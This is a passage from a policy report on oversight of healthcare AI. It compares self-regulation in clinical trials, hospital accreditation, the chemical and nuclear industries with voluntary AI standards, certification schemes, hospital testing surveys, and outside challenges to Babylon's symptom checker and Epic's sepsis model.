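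*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reported that the number of registered studies rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. The study had no comparison group, but the editors' rule almost certainly caused most of the rise, which came around the journal editors' deadline and two years before Congress widened the legal duty to register.

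Getting researchers to register properly was harder. Of the 2,670 studies that industry registered in those months, 24% had no entry for the main outcome, the result the trial sets out to measure. A company that leaves this blank can later choose whichever result looks best. Four years later, 28% of trials in ten leading journals were still unregistered, according to research cited in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*.

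Editors also undercut one another. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials sent to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 that had not been properly registered in advance. Journals eventually published 155 of them, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. Only about a sixth of the published papers openly disclosed the problem. This is a free-rider problem, because a journal that rejects a good paper loses it to a less strict competitor. The sample contains only trials that *The BMJ*'s editors had flagged, so it can't show how common late registration is. Still, 146 of the 176 had been registered late and only 23 had never been registered, which shows how far the norm has spread.

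The editors' rule had a bigger gap. A company could hide a bad result by not submitting it to a journal, leaving editors nothing to reject. A 2007 law and a 2016 regulation addressed this by requiring researchers to post summary results for certain US trials within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, whether or not they publish a paper. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* also notes that the law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols, which is later than the editors allow.

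The law allows heavy penalties, but the FDA has barely used its powers to enforce it. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* puts the maximum fine at $14,724 per study per day, or more than $5 million a year. FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, and in March the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. By July its public list, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October. The editors had weaker powers than the FDA, but their rule worked quickly because they could refuse a paper the day it arrived.

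### Accredited hospitals and inspected hospitals

American hospitals must pass an inspection to receive payments from Medicare. A hospital can have its state's agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor, and about three-quarters choose an accreditor. The Joint Commission accredits over 80% of those hospitals. Its surveyors arrive unannounced every 18 to 36 months. They mostly check staffing, policies and procedures, and look less at whether patients recover.

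*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used records of 4.2 million Medicare admissions and adjusted for how ill the patients were and for hospital features such as size and location.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
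| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The only statistically significant differences were in medical readmissions and patients' ratings, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Joint Commission hospitals did no better overall than those that used a smaller accreditor.

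Every hospital in the study was inspected, so the study compared private inspectors with public ones. It did not test whether accreditation is better than no inspection, though its results are often taken to mean that accreditation does nothing. The difference in medical deaths also narrowly missed the study's threshold for statistical significance, which was strict to account for several comparisons. If the difference is real, it amounts to one fewer death for every 250 patients, which would matter a great deal.

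The two groups of hospitals also differed greatly. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and most were rural. Statistical adjustment may not fully account for these differences. Lam and colleagues expected any remaining bias to favour accreditation, since richer hospitals are more likely to pay for it.

Pellegrini (2019), in an American College of Surgeons column, replied that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. Pellegrini counted 170 published studies with a statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four went against it. However, Lam and colleagues point out that much of the earlier research measured procedures that the Joint Commission emphasises and checks, so hospitals that have prepared for accreditation should do well on them. Studies of patients' health are more evenly split,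 though they still lean towards accreditation. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, found 15 such studies with a positive effect and five with none.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) analysed admissions at 1,984 hospitals in the weeks before, during and after a Joint Commission inspection. A smaller share of patients admitted during the inspection died, and the death rate then returned to normal. Staff evidently could provide safer care when watched, but the inspection did not change what they did afterwards.

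The government has its own doubts about private accreditors. In June 2026 CMS, which runs Medicare, issued a rule covering the nine organisations that accredit hospitals and similar providers for the programme. Some had sold consulting services to the hospitals they inspected or warned them before a visit (Slater, 2026, *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*). Some providers had also kept their accreditation after losing their place in Medicare or Medicaid (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation organizations, limits fee-based consulting*). The rule takes effect in June 2027.

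### Chemical companies that marked their own work

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its six codes listed over 100 management practices. The codes called for companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much.

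Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did so over Responsible Care.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. They used a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that factories must report, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals that trigger an emergency response in smaller amounts, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a factory of a given size and line of business would normally release each year, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that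 estimate.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. When King and Lenox used a stricter method, which mainly compares each company's performance before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but more confident that it had not made them better.

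The whole industry's toxic releases, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the decade. A trade association could truthfully have advertised that its members were polluting much less, and only a comparison with non-members showed that the programme had caused little of the drop. Responsible Care may have put pressure on non-members, who did improve faster after 1990. Lenox later attributed most of the drop to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

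The study has limits. Members may have reported their releases more honestly than non-members, which would make them look dirtier at the start. Its statistical models explain little of why some companies improved and others did not, and it did not measure accidents, which were the reason for the programme. It covers Responsible Care only up to 1996, and by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of plant security. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research directly helped the programme improve.

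King and Lenox also explain why a weak scheme can be worse than none. Without a scheme, outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones by how they respond to criticism. Once both kinds have joined, membership gives the careless ones a "smoke screen" that hides the difference. A careless maker of AI scribes might therefore gain more by signing a voluntary code than by staying out.

### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

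A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The companies that ran US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, as a presidential panel had recommended. INPO writes performance objectives, and its teams visit every plant to check whether it meets them. Many of the inspectors have run reactors, so they know where to look for problems.

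Nuclear companies had an unusually strong reason to care about each other's mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one plant has a serious accident, the owners of all the others help pay for the damage. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* reports that a single mutual insurer provides essentially all property cover for US nuclear utilities. Devanney's claim is plausible because the plants own that insurer together, which gives it good reason to ask what the inspectors found.

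The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight with the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. In one case, the NRC did its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two bodies still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026).

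Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and no American reactor has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. But serious accidents were already rare, the NRC tightened its rules after 1979, and every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The case for INPO is based on informed judgement rather than a measured effect like those in the hospital and chemical studies.

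After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the White House commission investigating it considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would come on top of strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### Who checked, and what failure cost

| Scheme | Who checked | What happened to those who failed | Regulator behind it |
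|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Nobody routinely; insurers and courts after an accident | A lawsuit they would probably lose | None |
| Trial registration | Journal editors, when a paper arrived | Rejection, though another journal often took the paper | None until the law; the FDA since then, with no fines listed by July 2026 |
| Hospital accreditation | Private accreditors paid by the hospital | Possible loss of accreditation, which put Medicare income at risk | CMS, which approves the accreditors |
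| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Each company assessed itself | Offers of help, but no expulsions | None for the codes |
| INPO | Visiting teams that included plant operators | Pressure from other members, and possibly trouble with insurers | The NRC, which could shut the plant |

The anaesthesia standards, which best support the view that industry can manage without a regulator, still relied on the state, because injured patients could sue in its courts. Journal editors relied on a registry that the government had built, and King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's failings only because federal law made factories report what they released.

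A regulator in the last column does not guarantee compliance either. The FDA has had legal powers over the reporting of trial results for years, yet almost 30% of the studies that probably fall under those powers still have not reported results. INPO's members had more reason to fear their regulator, because the NRC had acted on INPO's findings at least once.

### Software that changes between checks

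Hospitals, factories and reactors change slowly enough for an inspector to visit every year or two, but AI software may change too quickly for that. A sepsis model retrained every six months would go through three to six versions between two Joint Commission surveys, so an inspector could approve one version and never see the next. The Joint Commission's AI certification will face this problem if it works on a similar cycle. An accreditor could avoid part of the problem by checking whether the hospital tests each new version, but the drop in deaths during survey weeks suggests that some hospitals would test most carefully when they expected an inspection.

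The anaesthesia standards carry over better to AI, because they told people what to do during every operation, whatever machine was used. A hospital could require clinicians to compare a sample of AI-written notes with the recordings each week, and the rule would still apply after the supplier changed the software. Insurers would find it harder to help. When an anaesthetist fails to notice a disconnected ventilator, the injury is obvious within minutes and a claim follows. If an AI scribe leaves out an allergy, the patient may be harmed years later in another hospital, and nobody may trace the harm to the note. By the time insurers had enough claims to set a premium, the supplier would have replaced the version responsible.

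Registration could work for software if developers published their test plan and pass mark before testing each version. This would stop a company from running several tests and reporting the best one. But a journal can only refuse to publish, and an AI company can sell its product without publishing anything. Hospitals would have to take on the editors' role and refuse to buy any version without a registered test, and Blanco and colleagues' findings suggest that some would buy it anyway.

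Codes like Responsible Care's would not go out of date when AI software is updated, because they described how to manage a company and set no limits on results. But this also let companies comply without improving. Healthcare AI also has no equivalent of the federal pollution database. If developers of AI scribes signed a voluntary code, researchers could not repeat King and Lenox's study, because no law requires developers to report how many errors their products put into patients' notes.

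INPO's methods suit changing systems because its inspectors return regularly and look at how people run a plant. The conditions that made companies accept those inspections are harder to copy. INPO had only 27 members at the time of NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, and regulation limited how much they competed. Thousands of hospitals use AI, and the companies that supply them compete fiercely. A developer that showed a competitor's engineers how its sepsis model fails might lose customers to that competitor, and it would not have to pay if the competitor's model harmed a patient.

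## Voluntary standards for healthcare AI

By late 2026, voluntary schemes offered certificates to US hospitals that governed their AI well, and accreditation to software companies. Most of these schemes check how an organisation manages its AI tools, and very few test whether the tools work.

### CHAI and its plan for assurance laboratories

CHAI originally wanted to test products. Brian Anderson, a former family doctor, helped found it in 2021 while working at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. CHAI relaunched as an independent non-profit in March 2024, Fierce Healthcare reports. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million. Some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, on undisclosed terms. CHAI's 3,000 member organisations also include rural health systems and patient advocates,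 according to the Joint Commission (2025).

In late 2023, CHAI's leaders proposed a national network of assurance laboratories, independent bodies that would test AI products against agreed standards before hospitals bought them. Anderson spoke of about 30 laboratories, located so that their patients would reflect the country's geography and population. He said at least 32 companies had expressed interest.

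CHAI never settled how the laboratories would work. In October 2024 about 80 people from member organisations met to discuss who the customers would be, who would pay, how laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. The plan collapsed early in 2025, and CHAI did not announce a change of direction until June.

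Anderson attributes the change to what hospitals wanted. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told Anderson that overseeing a handful of models already cost it millions of dollars a year, so it could not afford to oversee many more. After similar conversations, CHAI concluded that its members cared more about monitoring tools in use than about testing them before purchase. Politics may also have played a part, since the Biden administration had promoted the laboratories and the plan ended around the start of Trump's second term. But the new administration did not publicly attack CHAI until October 2025, months after the change.

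A rich hospital's complaint is a poor guide to what small hospitals need, because a hospital with its own data scientists can test a model before buying it and may well worry more about monitoring. A rural hospital with no data scientists would have gained most from a laboratory that tested models for it.

CHAI instead chose partner companies that sell software for overseeing AI. One of them, Signal1, can produce a CHAI "model card" for each of a hospital's tools. The card is a standard summary that includes the tool's known risks and limits. In February 2026 a Signal1 representative said CHAI had told partners to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

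One partnership does resemble the original plan. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supplied patient records with identifying details removed, and the company BeeKeeper AI uses them to test different developers' heart failure algorithms inside a secure system. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are working on a similar laboratory for cardiovascular AI. Because both projects focus on cardiovascular AI, neither would help a hospital choose an AI scribe or a sepsis model.

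After the government attacked CHAI, Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition but, according to Anderson, no healthcare providers did. In early 2026, before CHAI had finished its most practical work, an executive who had worked closely with it told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that it had "thus far failed to deliver".

### The seven elements of the 2025 guidance

Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, their joint guidance of September 2025, has seven elements:

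1. **Governance:** people with suitable expertise oversee AI tools and keep the hospital's board informed about how staff use them and with what results.
2. **Privacy and transparency:** the hospital protects patients' data and, when appropriate, tells patients that AI directly affects their care.
3. **Data security:** the hospital encrypts records, restricts access and limits what suppliers may do with exported data.
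4. **Monitoring:** the hospital asks suppliers how they tested a tool, then keeps checking it in use. Tools that inform clinical decisions get more frequent checks than administrative ones.
5. **Reporting:** the hospital confidentially reports AI-related safety events to an independent organisation that can share the lessons.
6. **Risk and bias:** the hospital finds out whether developers trained and tested the tool on patients like its own.
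7. **Training:** staff learn how to use each tool and what its limits are.

A hospital that took voluntary standards seriously would ask the supplier of a sepsis model for its test results and run the model on the records of the hospital's own past patients. It would check whether the model missed more cases in some groups than in others, name someone to monitor the alerts, and retest the model when the supplier changed the software.

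A hospital could also claim to follow the guidance while doing much less than it recommends, because there is no pass mark and many of the recommendations are qualified by phrases such as "when possible" or "as appropriate". CHAI (2025) presented this flexibility as a way to suit organisations of any size. That is reasonable, because a small clinic could not meet a rule written for the Mayo Clinic. But if a hospital's sepsis model starts to miss cases, the guidance gives no threshold for how many missed cases are too many.

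Joint Commission and CHAI recommend voluntary reporting, arguing that it spreads knowledge and makes new regulatory requirements less likely. Supporters of binding rules fear the second effect. The reports are "blinded", meaning they conceal which hospital sent them. Hospitals will probably admit more this way, but patients will not learn where the failures happened.

Hospitals now have at least one specialised place to report AI errors. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, opened its existing network to reports about AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

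CHAI turned the guidance into more detailed playbooks in 2026, with help from more than 100 healthcare organisations. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the playbooks cover eight subjects, including assessing risk, dealing with suppliers and managing a tool throughout its working life. They define baseline controls, but each hospital still interprets them for itself.

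*A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026) compares an earlier CHAI guide with a guideline from South Korea's science ministry. Seven specialists, four based in the United States and three in South Korea, scored each document from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The CHAI guide scored higher on practical tools (4 against 3) and public access (5 against 3). The Korean guideline scored higher on governance (5 against 3) and on operational maturity (4 against 2), which measures how far a document has been put into practice. A score of 2 means that pilots have been planned but not carried out.

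The specialists scored documents, so the Korean guideline's higher marks are not evidence that Korean patients are safer. CHAI's low mark for maturity is partly out of date, because hospitals can now seek certification based on its work.

### How a hospital earns certification

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in early June 2026, days after CHAI released the playbooks. Any healthcare organisation may apply, including those the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The standards cover governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The Joint Commission does not certify individual products.

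Reviewers may check, for example, whether a hospital has written down which uses of AI it permits and which it prohibits, as Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) explains. They also use a method from ordinary hospital surveys called a tracer. Joel Klein, the chief digital and information officer at Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey, described it in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026):

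1. The assessor picks one tool from the hospital's list of AI products.
2. The hospital produces everything connected with it, including the supplier's contract, the data used to evaluate the tool, the plan for introducing it and the assessment of its risks.
3. The assessor asks the people who are supposed to use the tool whether they do, and whether it helps or hinders them.

At Hackensack, the assessor chose a long, heavily negotiated contract with one of the network's biggest corporate partners. An emergency nurse told the assessor that staff treated the tool's output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

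The tracer is a better check than reading policies because the assessor talks to users, who may never have heard of a policy, however well a committee wrote it. But the assessor can only choose tools from the hospital's own list, and so may miss a chatbot that doctors use on their phones. The assessor also reviews how the hospital evaluated a tool without repeating the evaluation, so a hospital could earn the certificate with a mediocre sepsis model if it followed a sensible process in choosing and monitoring it.

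Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health network in the country to earn the certification. It is unclear how many others have earned it since. Even 200 would be less than 1% of the more than 22,000 organisations that the Joint Commission accredits or certifies.

Hackensack volunteered because it was confident in its existing practices. Klein said AI had been part of the network's identity "long before the Joint Commission launched this new program". Preparing for the review may have improved some of those practices, but the certificate mainly confirms that they were already good.

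The Joint Commission's leaders say in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) that they designed the certification for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. A clinic with two AI tools and a network with hundreds may both deserve the certificate yet do very different amounts of testing, so patients should be careful about what they infer from it.

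### Software companies, radiology departments and scribes

URAC, another US accreditor, runs one of several schemes that cover AI developers as well as care providers. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that its first healthcare AI accreditations went to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx in August 2026. This scheme too is about governance. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives a favourable account of going through the review, but an organisation that has done so has good reason to want buyers to value the result.

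In December 2026, the American College of Radiology launched an accreditation programme that covers how radiology facilities govern, introduce and monitor AI, with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Radiology is a promising place to try this because a later scan or biopsy often shows whether the software was right. A department can therefore measure its tools' errors more easily than a clinic can measure those of an AI scribe.

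The AMA's October 2026 framework for sharing responsibility covers AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The AMA cannot make a developer accept its share of responsibility, but hospitals could write the framework into their contracts. Courts might also come to treat it as the expected standard of care, as they did with the anaesthesia standards, which gained much of their force that way.

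NHS England warned in June 2025 that clinicians were widely using AI scribes that did not meet its requirements. It later set up a register on which suppliers themselves certify that their products comply.

Self-certification was also the weakness of Responsible Care. But NHS England represents the customers, an advantage the chemical trade association lacked. Someone would first have to check suppliers' declarations. If NHS England then struck off a supplier for a false one and hospitals stopped buying from it, the lost sales could be a heavier penalty than many fines.

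### How many hospitals test their own models

The best evidence on hospitals' conduct comes from the American Hospital Association's annual national technology survey. Paige Nong and colleagues used it in a 2025 *Health Affairs* study. They found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

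These figures look worse than some others from the same survey because the shares depend on how many of its models a hospital must test to be counted. The table covers only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of test | Any models, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any models, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |

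Nong and colleagues' results are very close to the stricter count for 2023.

Testing became more thorough between the two years. The 2025 guidance cannot have caused this, because hospitals answered the second survey between April and September 2024. CHAI's earlier work might have helped a little. A federal anti-discrimination rule issued in May 2024 might also have helped, since it gave hospitals a year to start making reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in such tools. Many hospitals may simply have had more time to test models they already owned.

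The hospitals reported on their own behaviour, and only about half of those invited replied. In 2024, 21% of the hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested their models for bias, although the survey asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's technology.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the next survey, from 2025. It found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. Scribes were the most common use of any kind of AI, at 73% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The study measured adoption, not testing, and the 2024 questions about testing covered only predictive models. The improvement in the table therefore does not show whether hospitals test their scribes.

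### The "responsibility vacuum"

For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists, mostly in the United States, about what happens to AI tools after hospitals install them. Nearly all knew that models can become less accurate as patients, treatments or equipment change. Many could describe a model that had failed, but in nearly every case somebody had noticed the failure by chance or during an occasional check.

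The chief medical informatics officer of a major academic hospital recalled that the hospital had no monitoring about five years earlier, but then decided to check each model at least once a year. At another large institution, staff looked at a tool's performance "at some time point down the road" and compared it with the published results. One interviewee remembered a non-AI laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher found that the data made no sense. An AI tool that depended on those results would have been wrong too.

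In a 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some models after installing them. A hospital that had evaluated a model once, a year after installing it, could truthfully have said yes. Three-quarters also said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four groups. This may reflect careful oversight, or each group may assume another is doing the work.

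Owens and colleagues found several reasons why hospitals neglect to monitor their AI tools. No one profession is responsible for monitoring, and it earns less recognition than building something new. Hospitals also fear being "left behind" if they slow down. The most troubling reason is legal. Courts do not always hold an institution liable for harm that it says it never knew about. Monitoring a sepsis model creates a record of its failures that would not otherwise exist, and an injured patient's lawyer may ask for that record.

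Hospitals that follow voluntary standards may take on a legal risk that less careful hospitals avoid, which is a serious problem for such standards. Certification could help if courts began to treat monitoring as normal practice, so that failing to monitor became evidence of negligence. A legal duty to monitor would have the same effect more quickly, and for every hospital.

The study is small, and Owens and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts and recommendations, a method that tends to reach people who already worry about the subject. Yet many interviewees worked at institutions that should be better at monitoring than most, and the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI at any of them. The study came out in the same month as the Joint Commission's guidance, so it describes how hospitals behaved before the certification existed.

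### What small hospitals can do

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test predictive AI models locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a growing divide between richer and poorer hospitals.

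Small hospitals may need local tests more than large ones do, because developers seldom train models on patients like theirs. Owens and colleagues cite a review of published diagnostic algorithms in which 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states contributed none. One of their interviewees complained that people watch how well a widely used model works at a large academic health system but not at a small community clinic, where it will break without anyone noticing.

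For years small hospitals had some protection from the risks of AI because they used less of it, but this is changing. Richwine and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size, ownership and finances, and found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. They found no clear difference for generative AI. An AI scribe needs little connection to a hospital's other systems, so a small hospital can install one without the technical staff who might have tested it.

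The Joint Commission and CHAI accept monitoring by a supplier or another outside company. For many small hospitals, that will be the only practical choice. But a company may then evaluate its own product, with nobody at the hospital able to question the result. Shared testing on many hospitals' records would be safer, and CHAI's laboratories might have provided it.

### Whether patients are better off

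No published study links any of these schemes to patients' health. This is unsurprising, since the Joint Commission's certification was only six months old in December 2026. Its older accreditation programme is not encouraging, because accredited hospitals have had about the same death rates as hospitals that state agencies inspect.

Simply comparing certified hospitals with others would not show how much certification changes what hospitals do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 certified hospitals monitor all their clinical models, compared with 60 out of 100 others. If 87 of the certified hospitals were already monitoring all their models before they applied, certification led only three to do more, rather than the 30 that the comparison suggests.

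If more hospitals apply than the Joint Commission can review at once, it could learn more by choosing at random which to review first, then comparing that group with those still waiting. Researchers could count how many sepsis cases each hospital's model missed, how long those patients waited for antibiotics, and how many errors remained in signed notes. Hospitals would have to agree to share those figures, including any that reflect badly on them.

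## Public challenge by outside testers

In a public challenge, outsiders test a product or a safety claim and publish what they find, so that the maker has to respond. Anyone with access can start one without waiting for a new law or for companies to agree on a standard. Some challenges have led large companies to change their products, but this has often taken years, and patients kept using the products in the meantime.

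Public challenge by outside testers works only if the maker publishes a claim specific enough to be proved wrong and someone outside the company has enough access to test it. Buyers or patients must then hear the result, and the maker must have something to lose by ignoring it. When hospitals test their own AI tools, patients and other buyers usually don't hear the results because the hospitals keep them private.

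### A cancer doctor and Babylon's symptom checker

Babylon Health was a British company that offered online GP appointments and a chatbot that asked about people's symptoms and advised them what to do. David Watkins, an NHS cancer specialist, began warning about the chatbot in 2017 under the Twitter name Dr Murphy. He entered the symptoms of invented patients and posted videos of the results. One patient was a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain. MedCity News reports that the app suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, although a doctor would first want to rule out a heart attack.

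Watkins could test the app without permission because anyone could use it. In June 2018 Babylon announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for trainee GPs, where the average pass mark was 72%. It also released a paper comparing the system with doctors. Hamish Fraser, Enrico Coiera and David Wong replied that November with *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet*. They objected that doctors, rather than patients, had entered the symptoms, and that the paper used few cases and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They found no convincing evidence that the system would perform better than doctors in realistic conditions, and thought it might do much worse.

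Outsiders could not examine the evidence the NHS relied on. Before trialling Babylon's symptom checker in NHS 111, its telephone advice service, the NHS tested it on every serious incident reported in the trial area. The checker gave appropriate advice each time, according to IE University's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, but further details of the test do not appear to be public.

Watkins also complained to the MHRA, which replied in August 2019. Pulse reports that he felt nobody was taking the steps needed to protect patients, and in February 2020 he gave up his anonymity at a Royal Society of Medicine event because an anonymous critic's voice "isn't as strong". Digital Health's *Babylon Health tries to rubbish noted Twitter critic as ‘troll’* (2020) describes how Babylon responded by calling him a troll. The company accused him of more than 6,000 misleading attacks, which he denied to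 Prospect, and said that he had run about 2,400 tests and found 20 genuine errors. It could count his tests because it had his records as a user. An entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Babylon Health AI Chatbot Faces Criticism Over Unsafe Medical Advice* (2020), lists this use of his data as a privacy concern. Babylon's response would have given other doctors reason to hesitate before testing a health app.

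Watkins was looking for failures, so his videos could show that a fault existed but not how often real patients encountered it, as Babylon was entitled to point out. But a chatbot that overlooks a possible heart attack needs fixing even if the error is rare. Prospect reported that Babylon improved the chatbot, though Watkins said in 2020 that some of the faults from 2017 were still there.

According to Patient Safety Learning, the MHRA met Watkins in October 2020 and later wrote to him that it had concerns about the tool and was exploring how to address them. The public learned of these concerns only in March 2021, when Lintern (2021) reported them in *The Independent*, along with Babylon's claim that people had used the checker millions of times. The regulator had limited power because British rules put Babylon's service in the same class as spectacles and sticking plasters, Medical Brief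 notes, so the company could declare its own product compliant. The MHRA announced no penalty, and Babylon's British business collapsed in 2023 because it ran out of money.

### Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, although Epic had published little about how well it worked. That June, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. External validation means testing a model on patients or sites whose data wasn't used to build it. Epic had built the sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three other health systems.

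The researchers calculated the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had told customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 at Michigan.

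At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It would have sent alerts for 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Clinicians treated many of the missed patients promptly, so not every miss caused harm. The alerts also added little. Only 183 of the stays with an alert, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time.

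Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as customers should before using it. A lower threshold would have caught more cases, but it could not have raised the area under the curve above 0.63, because that measure takes every threshold into account. Raising it would require changing the model, for example by retraining it on local patients.

In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Epic had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. This dependence was a problem because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics for sepsis hardly needs an alert about it. Epic may have planned some of these changes before the study,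 but they closely match the criticisms.

This challenge worked better than Watkins's because the researchers measured an error rate on real patients and the buyers were hospitals, whose staff read medical journals and can complain to their supplier. Someone outside a hospital could not have done the study, which required both the model and the patient records. The researchers had both because they worked for one of Epic's customers.

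### ChatGPT Health and other chatbots tested in 2026

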